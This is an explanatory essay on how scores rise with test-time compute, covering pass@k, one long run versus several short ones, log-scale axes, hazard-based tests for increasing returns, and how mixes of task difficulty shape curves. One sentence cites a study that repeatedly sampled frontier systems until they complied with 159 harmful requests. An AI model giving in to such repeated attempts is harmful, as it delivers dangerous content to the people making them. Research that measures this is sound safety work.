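# Accelerating returns to test-time compute: how to read the curves and where the gains level off

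## Test-time compute and the ways to spend it

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation an AI system uses on a task after training. For most of the past decade, developers improved their systems by training larger models on more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of the gains since January 2025 to further training of existing models and to extra computation at the time of use. A system usually does better when it can work longer on a problem. Researchers plot scores against compute, and on hard problems the curve sometimes bends upward. To interpret that bend, readers need to know how the system used the compute and how the curve was drawn.

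### What the compute buys

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its output one token at a time. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each token takes about two operations per parameter, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model with eight billion parameters therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the preceding text. Tokens are a convenient but slightly uneven unit of compute, because a token late in a long run takes more operations than an early one. Compute can also be measured in dollars or hours. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, adds that a full account should include all the resources the work uses, such as those for experiments an agent runs along the way.

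Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the extra tokens take more compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought answers "sugar cube" and makes up reasons to support it. A reasoning model works through the riddle line by line, checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues, and gives the better answer, a coffee bean.

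An agent is a model wrapped in software, known as scaffolding, that passes its commands to tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and returns the results as text. An agent working on a bug writes a change, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, and every round uses tokens. A long run can produce more text than the model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model summarise its earlier work whenever the running text passed 130,000 tokens, which let single runs on their main benchmarks continue for 5 to 30 million tokens.

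### One long run or several short ones

Serial compute puts a system's whole token budget into one run, in which later work builds on earlier work. Parallel compute divides the budget among independent runs. A long run gives an agent room to explore and fix its mistakes, while several short runs raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) applies both serial and parallel scaling to agents that search the web. The serial version raises the number of searches an agent may make in one run. Because agents often stop before using all their searches, the experimenters also gave them extra budget after the first answer and told them to keep looking. The parallel version starts several independent searches and combines their answers. Many systems mix the two, for instance by producing several solutions in parallel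 and then refining the best one. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) calls this hybrid scaling.

Suppose a model has to solve an equation with a budget of one million tokens, where the budget is the most compute it may spend on one task. It makes ten separate attempts of 100,000 tokens each. Two attempts give the correct answer, 42. Five give 36, and the other three give three different wrong numbers.

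Had the model made only one of these attempts, its chance of being right would have been two in ten. With five attempts drawn from the ten, the chance that at least one is right is much higher: there are 252 ways to choose five from ten, and only 56 of them miss both correct attempts, so the chance is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. With all ten it is 100%. Researchers call this quantity pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. In general, if C of N attempts are correct,

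pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the N − C wrong attempts) ÷ (ways to choose k from all N).

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues define coverage as the share of problems in a benchmark for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

Coverage counts the problem above as solved, but one answer still has to be chosen, and whatever chooses it is called the verifier. A short program that substitutes each number back into the equation would reject 36 and accept 42, while a majority vote would return 36. For computer code the verifier is often a suite of tests, and for formal mathematics it is a proof checker. In both cases, extra coverage leads directly to more solved problems. Brown and colleagues found that a weak model solved 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250 attempts. They also point out that coverage alone proves little, because a model that gives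 every possible text a non-zero probability will produce every correct answer given enough attempts.

How one long run compares with several short ones depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues held the total budget fixed and measured how often a model succeeds when it spends everything on one run, and how often at least one of ten runs succeeds when each gets a tenth. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that the models answered without tools, ten short runs beat one long one by 60.6% to 41.7% at the largest budget. The gap was only 65.3% to 62.5% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and 70.1% to 67.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software engineering work.

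Splitting a token budget across ten short runs beats spending it on a single run only if each short run is long enough. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ten runs overtook the single run at a total of about 219,000 tokens, but on FrontierMath they did so only at 9 to 10 million. With smaller budgets, each run stopped before it had made much progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of the newest did worse with ten runs than with one, though that result is based on only twelve problems. All these figures count a problem as solved if any answer the model submitted along the way was correct, so they assume a verifier that never makes mistakes.

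### From the o1 chart to the capability curve

The standard picture of test-time compute dates from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a fifteen-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States, against training compute in one scatter plot and test-time compute in another. In both, accuracy rose steadily from left to right. The announcement also reported gains from parallel compute: o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% when it took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a trained scoring model ranked 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% with one attempt.

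Both plots had a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step to the right multiplied the compute. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, pointed out at the time that accuracy rose linearly while compute rose exponentially. In its own test, o1 took 70 hours to get through 400 puzzles, while GPT-4o took 30 minutes. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) calls OpenAI's picture the chart "that started it off" and notes that its compute axis had no numbers. Outsiders could see that more compute helped, but not how much more each gain required.

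OpenAI's next model, o3, followed within months. Its best score on ARC-AGI was 88%, against 32% for o1, and many readers took this for a leap in ability. Forethought objected that OpenAI had never tested the two models at the same cost. The high setting of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle and used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the low setting of o1. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark. Some of the improvement surely came from a better model, but scores at different compute budgets don't show how much.

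Evaluators increasingly ask for the whole curve. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that if the score is still rising when the test stops, the reported figure is only a lower bound on what the model can do. For example, no model that AISI tested could complete one particular simulated cyberattack with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that a fixed budget can also rank systems in the wrong order. The curves of two systems may cross, in which case the budget determines which one scores higher. METR thinks the curves for agents and people usually cross this way today, with agents ahead at small budgets and people ahead at large ones. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Noam Brown of OpenAI argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for judging a model's danger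 as well as its ability.

Curves are expensive to measure, and METR considers one number good enough when the score stops changing beyond a modest compute budget. But finding out whether the score levels off this way requires measuring a fair stretch of the curve.

An evaluator can build a curve by following a single run and recording the score as tokens accumulate, or by launching separate runs with different budgets. METR notes that the two methods agree only if the agent works the same way whatever budget it expects, and an agent told it has a week may well start differently from one told it has a day. McFadyen and colleagues follow single runs and give credit from the first correct submission onward, even if the model later abandons its answer, so their curves can never fall. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores dropped on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench,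 a set of medical conversations where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

### Bends, plateaus and ceilings

A curve accelerates when each equal step along the stated horizontal axis adds more to the score than the step before. A plateau is a range of budgets over which more compute brings no measurable gain. A ceiling is the score the curve approaches as the budget grows without limit. The invented figures below sketch a curve with all three features on a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the budget by ten.

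| Budget per problem (tokens) | Problems solved | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 2% | |
| 100 thousand | 5% | 3 points |
| 1 million | 15% | 10 points |
| 10 million | 40% | 25 points |
| 100 million | 62% | 22 points |
| 1 billion | 70% | 8 points |
| 10 billion | 70% | 0 points |

The curve is a stretched S. It accelerates up to 10 million tokens, then climbs more slowly, and is flat from a billion tokens onward. This plateau at 70% may not be the ceiling, because the curve could rise again at budgets nobody has tried.

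Evaluators need a rule for deciding when a curve is flat. McFadyen and colleagues look at the last doubling of the budget and call remaining growth weak if it is less than one percentage point per tenfold increase, or 0.3 points for the doubling. This rule is sensitive to chance on small benchmarks. With twelve FrontierMath problems and five runs of each, one late success moves the score by 1.7 points, enough to make a plateau look like continued growth. A plateau can also come from the test set-up, since a cap on the number of turns, a time limit or poor handling of long text will flatten a curve just as the limits of the model's ability will.

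People often conflate three questions about such a curve: whether it bends upward, whether it ever flattens, and whether it would look the same on harder problems. The answers are largely independent. In the table, an evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have seen gains of 3, 10 and 25 points, with no sign that the next three steps would add 22, 8 and 0. Whether the curve bends upward depends on the range measured and the axis chosen. On a linear token axis, the same figures bend downward from the start.

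Opinions about the flattening of returns to test-time compute have differed since o1 appeared. One commenter on *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from January 2025, argued that search at test time "asymptotes hard", citing chess, which computers would have solved in the 1960s if examining more positions were enough. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a plateau in every period of model releases it examined, but also that the largest useful budget grew over time. McFadyen and colleagues found that some curves were flat within 16,000 tokens and others were still rising at 50 million. Where the gains level off therefore depends on the model, task and set-up.

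Harder problems could change the curve in more than one way, and the difference matters for forecasting. They might shift it to the right, so that the system in the table needs 100 million tokens to solve 40% of them, up from 10 million on the easier problems. A larger budget would then make up the difference. Or they might lower the ceiling to 20%, in which case no budget would reach 40%. Measurements on the easier problems would be the same in both cases.

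## How the choice of axes bends a curve

The invented curve in the last table bends upward on a logarithmic token axis and downward on a linear one. Both plots are correct, and a short calculation shows when a curve bends in opposite directions on the two axes.

### What a logarithmic axis adds

Let S be the score as a function of compute C. S′ is the slope on a linear axis, meaning the points gained per extra unit of compute, and S″ is the rate at which that slope changes. On a logarithmic axis the horizontal position is ln C, the natural logarithm of compute. A small step along this axis multiplies C by a fixed factor, so it covers more units of compute the further right it starts. The slope on this axis is therefore

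dS/d(ln C) = C·S′

and differentiating once more gives

d²S/d(ln C)² = C·S′ + C²·S″.

The term C²·S″ reflects the curve's bend on a linear axis, and it is negative when each extra dollar raises the score less than the one before. The term C·S′ comes from the log axis, where each equal step to the right adds more dollars than the previous step, and it is positive whenever the score is rising. If C·S′ outweighs a negative C²·S″, the curve accelerates on a log axis even though each extra dollar raises the score by less than the last. This happens when S′ falls more slowly than 1/C.

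If a score equals the square root of the dollars spent, budgets of $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 give scores of 1, 3.2, 10 and 31.6, so the three tenfold steps add 2.2, 6.8 and 21.6 points. With budget on a log axis, the curve gets steeper, even though the points gained per extra dollar fall from 0.24 to 0.076 to 0.024. Each step adds ten times as many dollars as the one before, and each dollar adds about a third as many points, so each step gains about three times as many points as the last.

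A score that rises with the logarithm of compute plots as a straight line on a log axis, which is the borderline between accelerating and slowing there. Its gain per dollar still falls as 1/C, where C is compute. A rising curve that accelerates on a linear axis also accelerates on a log axis, but a curve can accelerate on a log axis while its returns per dollar diminish steeply. "Accelerating returns" is therefore a weaker claim when the axis is logarithmic.

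### Blind retrying

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability q on each attempt. The attempts are independent, and a perfect verifier picks out any correct answer. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula as the baseline for sampling complete solutions, where n attempts take n times the compute of one. An extra attempt helps only if all the earlier ones failed, so attempt n + 1 adds q(1 − q)ⁿ to the chance of success. Because this gain shrinks with each attempt, the curve decelerates from the first attempt on a linear axis.

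For q = 0.001, the numbers on a log axis look quite different:

| Attempts | Chance of success | Gain from the last step | Gain per extra attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | | |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.9 points | 0.100 points |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.5 points | 0.095 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 53.7 points | 0.060 points |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 36.8 points | 0.004 points |

To find where the bend reverses, write (1 − q)ⁿ as e^(−λn), where λ = −ln(1 − q). For small q, λ is almost equal to q. The second derivative on the log axis then works out as

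d²P/d(ln n)² = λn·(1 − λn)·e^(−λn),

which is positive until λn = 1. The curve therefore accelerates until n is about 1/q, and at that point P is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

The model started from scratch each time, so its thousandth attempt was no more likely to succeed than its first. Yet an evaluator who stopped at 1,000 attempts would have seen gains of 0.9, 8.5 and 53.7 points from successive tenfold increases in attempts, and might well conclude that the model had gained a new ability. If q, the chance of success on each attempt, were one in a million, the same curve would appear three tenfold steps further right. Blind retrying bends the curve upward on any problem unless the model solves it more than 63% of the time at the first attempt.

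### Ord's objection to log-x charts

Toby Ord, who wrote Forethought's essay on the o1 chart, calls any chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis a log-x chart. Readers are more used to a logarithmic vertical axis, as in charts of Moore's law, the long exponential rise in the number of transistors on a chip. Exponential progress appears as a straight line on those charts, which makes it look only steady. A straight line on a log-x chart instead makes the results look better than they are, because it hides the exponential rise in cost that ARC Prize had pointed out for o1.

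Ord calls exponentially rising compute "the characteristic signature of brute force", because it often results from trying the most basic approach over and over. Computer scientists commonly treat it as a sign that a problem is intractable. But refined methods can also need exponentially more compute, so Ord argues that the chart can't show whether o1 is brute force. When Brown and colleagues sampled a model many times and kept any correct answer, their curves also looked roughly straight on a log-x chart between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this, because otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but the published data don't show by how much.

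In the retry example, brute force produces a curve that bends upward on one hard problem, so neither a straight line nor an upward bend is enough to show that a system uses its compute well.

Moving the whole curve to the left reduces the compute needed for every score by a constant factor, which Ord considers modest progress when the compute required grows exponentially. He would be more impressed by a higher ceiling, say 80% where earlier systems levelled off at 40%, or by a steeper slope. His example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game-playing program skip lines of play that cannot affect its choice of move. This halves the exponent in the compute required, which doubles the slope on a log-x chart. Ord also asks developers to plot brute force and human performance alongside their own systems, and to test old and new models over overlapping ranges of compute.

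Some replies accept the logarithm but dispute its importance. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that part of the growth in spending reflects models taking on larger tasks. A person's work costs twice as much for a job twice as long, which gives a line of slope 1 when cost and task length are both on log axes. Redwood expects models to follow a similar line for a while and then need much more compute for each further gain. On this view, spending is a warning sign only when it rises relative to the human cost of the same task. Redwood's curves use invented data to illustrate the distinction, so they don't show how much of the growth in spending comes from larger tasks. The argument also doesn't address Ord's point about a fixed set of problems, where the tasks don't get any larger.

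Thresholds could matter more than the slope of the curve. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* grants that poor returns may hold back everyday use, but suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. It leaves open whether this happens in practice. It sometimes does in at least one area, mathematics. OpenAI's *Model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* describes a model settling an open question that goes back to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Such a result may be worth a very large bill, even if each extra percentage point of success costs more than the last.

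A participant in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* suggests that the value of better models may grow exponentially along with their cost. If value followed human wages, a task twice as long would be worth twice as much and could not justify more than twice the compute, but the participant finds that assumption too simple. Ord responds that his complaint is about exploding costs, so scores on a benchmark that ignores cost could keep rising even if he is right. They therefore disagree partly about what the vertical axis should measure.

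### The vertical scale

*Log-linear Scaling is Worth the Cost due to Gains in Long-Horizon Tasks* responds to the argument from diminishing returns by changing what the vertical axis measures. Most benchmark questions take only a few steps, but much valuable work takes many, and one error can ruin the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, all k steps succeed with probability pᵏ. The post originally described the resulting gains as exponential. A commenter pointed out that pᵏ is only a polynomial in p, and that the length of the longest task a model can finish at a fixed success rate is what grows faster than linearly.

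Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the formula. For a success rate s,

longest task in steps ≈ ln s ÷ ln p.

If the target success rate s is 50%, a model with 90% accuracy per step can complete tasks of about 7 steps. At 99% the limit is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points of accuracy and going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9, but each makes the longest feasible task about ten times longer. A curve can therefore flatten near 100% when the vertical axis shows step accuracy, yet keep climbing when it shows task length.

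The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant throughout the task and that the model never repairs an error. When Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum over many turns without a chain of thought, accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models saw their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models did not show this effect of seeing earlier mistakes. The formula is therefore a guide to how the scales relate but can't replace a test on long tasks.

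*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) estimates from a standard scaling law that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the formula above, halving a small error rate per step doubles the feasible task length. On these assumptions, doubling the task length also takes about 90 times as much training compute. Growth in task length can look fast over time because developers have been multiplying their compute, even though the return on each multiplication stays small.

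Success rates themselves can go on several scales. Besides the raw percentage, a common choice is the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which stretches both ends of the range. Another is the number of nines of reliability. METR defines this as −log₁₀(1 − P), so that 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. METR's reason for using it is that a rise from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than one from 40% to 45%, for example when people want to stop checking the output. The retry example looks like this on all three scales:

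| Attempts | Raw success rate | Log-odds | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −6.9 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | 1.0% | −4.6 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −2.3 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10.0 | 4.3 |

The curve for the same model making the same independent guesses changes shape with the choice of axes. On a logarithmic horizontal axis, the raw rate accelerates and then slows down, the log-odds start out almost straight and later turn upward, and the number of nines keeps accelerating. On a linear horizontal axis, the raw rate and the log-odds both decelerate, while the number of nines rises in a straight line, by one about every 2,300 attempts.

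Games offer a similar pair of scales, win rate and Elo rating. In the standard model of game ratings, a player's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. Against an opponent of strength 1, strengths of 10, 100 and 1,000 win 91%, 99% and 99.9% of games. The win rate barely rises at the last step, but the Elo rating, which is a logarithm of strength, rises by the same amount each time. Fogelson and colleagues show that the choice between a bounded and an unbounded scale can determine what a forecast predicts. If two developers' compute grows exponentially at different rates, the gap between them eventually closes on any score with an upper limit, but it can stay open permanently on an unbounded scale such as nines of reliability. The right scale depends on what the user needs. A cheap phone can already beat the world chess champion, so someone who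 needs only that gains nothing from further Elo points.

Changing the vertical scale can create or remove a bend, but it can't make a flat curve rise. If the success rate stays the same as compute increases, so do the log-odds and the number of nines. Fogelson and colleagues cite a study of board games in which Elo ratings levelled off with more test-time compute, although Elo has no upper limit. Near 100%, though, a plateau in the raw score may hide gains in reliability. The difference between 99.9% and 99.99% is less than a tenth of a percentage point, and an evaluator needs thousands of trials to detect it.

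The units of a benchmark score also depend on which tasks the designers included. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* compares benchmark scores to reflections in a funhouse mirror, because they stretch some regions of ability and squeeze others. On a set of 300 mathematics problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved. The model may have become better at mathematics generally, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems require. Similarly, a steep stretch in a curve of score against compute may only mean that many of the problems become solvable at about the same budget. The post supports using such scores to rank models loosely, but not to measure whether progress is speeding up. It treats quantities with natural units, such as the time a task takes a person, as more reliable.

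### Testing for increasing returns on one problem

For a single problem with a clear right answer, there is a way to ask whether compute becomes more productive as a run goes on. It relies on the hazard, which is the chance of success in the next small unit of compute, given that the system has not succeeded yet. Adding up the hazard over all the compute spent so far gives the cumulative hazard,

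H = −ln(1 − P).

The cumulative hazard is H = −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, and it equals the number of nines multiplied by about 2.3. Under independent retrying, every attempt adds the same amount to H, so H is proportional to compute, C, and a plot of ln H against ln C is a straight line with slope 1. A slope above 1 means increasing returns, because later compute is more likely to solve a still-unsolved problem than earlier compute was, and a slope below 1 means diminishing returns. The slope is the elasticity of H with respect to compute, so at a slope of 1.5, 1% more compute raises H by about 1.5%.

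Statisticians use the same transformation to study how long things last. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) applies it to AI, with task length in place of compute, to describe how the chance that workers accept a model's output without edits declines as tasks get longer. A slope of 1 corresponds to a constant risk of fatal error per minute of work.

The table below shows three invented systems that all solve a problem 1% of the time with 100,000 tokens. They differ only in the slope of ln H against ln C.

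| Budget (tokens) | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 3.1% | 9.5% | 27% |
| 10 million | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 100 million | 27% | 99.995% | 100% |

The system with slope 0.5 gains about 2, then 6, then 18 points. Its curve accelerates on a log-x chart, even though it uses its compute less effectively than a system that restarts from scratch on each attempt. For any constant positive slope, the success rate accelerates on a log axis until it reaches 63%, so a reader needs the hazard plot to tell these systems apart.

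An evaluator can estimate the slope from two budgets by dividing the logarithm of the ratio of the hazards by the logarithm of the ratio of the budgets. If success rises from 5% to 20% when the budget quadruples, the hazard H rises from 0.051 to 0.223, a factor of 4.35, and the slope is ln 4.35 ÷ ln 4, or about 1.06. Retrying would give almost the same slope, 1. The estimate requires many runs on the same problem. OpenAI collected such data after its geometry result, when it measured how often its models solved that one problem at different levels of test-time compute. Small samples are too imprecise, since one success in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 25%.

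A user can also use the slope to decide whether to continue a run or start afresh. If the slope is a constant k, ten runs that each use a tenth of the budget have a combined cumulative hazard 10^(1−k) times that of one long run. This ratio is about three at a slope of 0.5 and about a third at a slope of 1.5. In the comparison by McFadyen and colleagues, which is a rough version of this test, ten short runs clearly beat one long run on Humanity's Last Exam. This suggests that the slope is below 1 on at least some of those questions.

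A slope above 1 may only reflect the tokens an agent needs before its first attempt. If an agent must use a million tokens to read a codebase before it can attempt anything, and simply retries from then on, the slope is 2 at two million tokens and falls to 1.1 by 11 million. Returns do increase over that range, but only because the initial reading is spread over more attempts. An evaluator should therefore check whether the slope stays above 1 well beyond the tokens needed for any such preparation.

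Averaging over problems of unequal difficulty lowers the slope. Suppose half the problems in a benchmark have a 10% chance of success per attempt, the other half have a 0.1% chance, and the model retries blindly on all of them. Each problem alone has a slope of 1. The average success rate is 5% after one attempt, 33% after ten, 55% after a hundred and 82% after a thousand. Calculating H from these averages gives a slope of 0.9 over the first tenfold increase in attempts and only about 0.3 over each of the next two. The slope falls because the model soon solves the easy problems, so the remaining failures come increasingly from the hard ones.

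Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this pattern in real data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The success rate on each of 128 mathematics problems followed the retry formula, but the average across all the problems approached 100% much more slowly.

A similar mistake can arise in measurements of how agents fail as tasks get longer. Ord and others concluded from such data that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. In one simulation where the risk within every task was constant, the standard fit to the pooled data gave a slope of 0.53. The same mathematics applies to successes that accumulate with compute, so a pooled slope below 1 is compatible with diminishing, constant or even increasing returns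 on the individual problems. A pooled slope above 1 is more informative, because no mixture of independent retries can produce it.

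## What makes returns to compute increase

A score curve can bend upward because of the mix of tasks in the benchmark or because of how the system works on each task. If a benchmark contains more tasks that need ten million tokens than tasks that need one million, its curve can steepen between those budgets even though no single task shows increasing returns. Alternatively, the system's early work on a task may make its later work more productive. Extra compute on a still-unsolved task becomes more valuable as the run goes on only in this second case.

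### The mix of tasks

McFadyen and colleagues credit each run from its first correct submission onward. On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, a run's score therefore jumps from zero to one when it first succeeds, and their curve is the average of these scores across runs. The curve's height at a given budget is the share of runs that have succeeded by then, and its slope on a log axis is the share that first succeed near that budget.

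Suppose benchmark A has 100 tasks. A system can't solve 10 of them at any budget, and it reliably solves each of the others once its budget passes a threshold for that task. It solves five tasks with 10,000 tokens, and the next four tenfold increases in budget add 10, 20, 30 and 25 more. Benchmark B has the same counts in reverse order.

| Budget per task (tokens) | Newly solvable, benchmark A | Score on A | Newly solvable, benchmark B | Score on B |
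|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 thousand | 5 | 5% | 25 | 25% |
| 100 thousand | 10 | 15% | 30 | 55% |
| 1 million | 20 | 35% | 20 | 75% |
| 10 million | 30 | 65% | 10 | 85% |
| 100 million | 25 | 90% | 5 | 90% |

The curve for benchmark A accelerates up to 10 million tokens, while the curve for benchmark B slows down after its first step. Both curves come from the same system and have the same ceiling of 90%. On every task, compute achieves nothing until it reaches the threshold, and any compute beyond that is wasted. The return per token still falls on both benchmarks.

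The curve bends more sharply when a benchmark's designer removes the tasks that current models solve with few tokens. In A, removing the 15 tasks that need at most 100,000 tokens leaves 85 tasks, with scores of 0%, 0%, 24%, 59% and 88%. On a small benchmark, a steep stretch may reflect only one or two problems. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget on FrontierMath from one million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, or 1.4 of the twelve problems.

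How long a task takes a human may help predict its threshold. Under blind retrying, the threshold depends only on the success rate, since a problem with chance q per attempt takes about 1/q attempts. The threshold is also gradual, because raising the chance of having solved the problem from 10% to 90% takes 22 times as many attempts. A coverage curve therefore shows roughly how success rates are distributed across the problems.

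### The coverage law and the spread of difficulty

In 2024, Brown and colleagues looked for a formula that would describe such curves. They adapted one that OpenAI had used to relate GPT-4's coding results to training compute, and fitted

coverage ≈ exp(a·kᵇ),

where k is the number of attempts and the constants a and b differ between models and benchmarks. Both constants are negative when coverage rises towards 100%. Many of the curves followed this formula closely for up to 10,000 attempts.

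Plotted against ln k, the formula's coverage curve steepens until coverage reaches 1/e, or about 37%, and then flattens, as its second derivative shows. Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. A curve of this form through those two points passes through 3.8%, 16% and 36% at 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, so the tenfold steps add about 3, 12, 20 and 21 points. The attempts were independent, so none of this acceleration came from the model making progress on a problem from one attempt to the next.

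Brown and colleagues called the fit less exact than the scaling laws for training compute, and it was worst on a set of formal proofs. The Pythia models failed every problem in a programming contest benchmark, even with 10,000 attempts per problem, and the formula can't produce zero coverage. Models from the same family had S-shaped curves with similar slopes at different horizontal positions, so a better model in the family needed fewer attempts by roughly the same factor at every level of coverage.

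The power law in k is surprising because blind retrying makes the chance of failure on any one problem shrink exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the power law to problems with very low success rates. After k attempts, a model has solved most problems whose success rate is well above 1/k and few of those well below it. If the share of problems with a success rate under q shrinks like q^β for small q, the share still unsolved shrinks like k^(−β). With β = 0.3, each tenfold increase in attempts halves the remaining failures.

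Schaeffer and colleagues found such tails in the success rates of Pythia models on mathematics and of repeated attempts to make frontier systems comply with 159 harmful requests. The average curve for Llama 3 8B Instruct did not follow a power law, even though its individual problems behaved as the retry formula predicts. The shape of the average curve therefore depends on how success rates are distributed across problems, and a new set of problems could change it.

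Training can change the distribution too. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studies a linear predictor that can be analysed exactly, with some targets much noisier than others. Failures fall as k^(−β), where β grows with the number of training examples up to a limit set by the noisiest targets. Further training still reduces failures by a constant factor, which moves the curve left on a log axis without making it steeper. Levi recommends using compute for training until β nears its limit, then for extra attempts. The parallel curves of Brown and colleagues would fit a family of models already at that limit, though this is speculative. Levi tested the theory in simulations, on image labels that people disagreed about, and on a small mathematics task, all of which are very different from an agent on a long run.

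The curves of individual problems show how much an average can hide. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, sampled 48 answers to each question from three models on competition mathematics, and from one of them on grade-school problems. They measured how often a majority vote among 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers was right, and had a clustering algorithm sort the resulting curves into four groups:

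| Type of question | Accuracy as the number of votes grows from 1 to 16 |
|---|---|
| Easy | At least 75% with one answer, then nearly flat |
| Responsive | Rises from about 35% to about 90% |
| Diminishing | Gains moderately, then levels off early |
| Hard | Stays below 25% |

More than 90% of the grade-school questions were easy, so their average curve could rise only a little. On the competition questions, the average gains came mostly from the responsive group. With an average budget of three answers per question, the best allocation gave 63–69% of the competition questions a single answer, because more votes would have changed little.

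The four groups are a useful description but weak evidence that questions naturally fall into four kinds. Zhai and colleagues told the algorithm to find four groups, and it would have found four in any data. Each accuracy at 16 votes also rests on only three separate votes, so a question can look responsive by chance. A majority vote can also settle on a wrong answer, so these curves differ from coverage curves.

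### Work that builds on itself

A system that retries from scratch throws away whatever its failed attempts discovered. Suppose instead that a solution needs m findings, one after another, and that the system keeps each finding once it has made it. While it looks for the next one, it has a constant chance λ of success per unit of compute. Each finding then takes 1/λ units on average, and the chance of having all m by compute C is

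P = 1 − e^(−λC)·[1 + λC + (λC)²/2! + … + (λC)^(m−1)/(m−1)!].

When C is small, this is close to (λC)^m/m!, so the chance of success grows as C^m. With m = 5 findings, doubling a small budget multiplies the chance by about 32.

The slope of P on a linear axis is λ·(λC)^(m−1)·e^(−λC)/(m−1)!, which rises until λC = m − 1. For m = 5, the curve therefore accelerates even on a linear axis until C = 4/λ, where P is about 37%. The table compares this system with one that needs the same five findings but starts over after every 1/λ units of compute.

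| Compute (multiples of 1/λ) | Keeps its findings | Gain from the last step | Restarts after every unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 4.9 points | 0.7% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 13.2 points | 1.1% |
| 4 | 37.1% | 18.6 points | 1.5% |
| 5 | 56.0% | 18.8 points | 1.8% |
| 6 | 71.5% | 15.5 points | 2.2% |
| 7 | 82.7% | 11.2 points | 2.5% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 7.3 points | 2.9% |

The restarting system gains about 0.4 points per unit. It needs about 127 units to reach 37%, while the system that keeps its findings needs four.

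This is a real case of increasing returns, and it shows up in the hazard plot. The slope of ln H against ln C starts near 5, falls to 2.7 at C = 4/λ and is still 2.0 at C = 8/λ, while blind retrying has a slope of 1 throughout. Splitting a small budget also greatly reduces the chance of success. With five findings, ten runs that each use a tenth of the budget together have one ten-thousandth of the chance of one run that uses all of it.

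In the comparison by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained less from splitting a budget, possibly because they are better at carrying their work forward. However, the trend is based on six models, and models that solve more tasks in one run have less to gain from ten runs.

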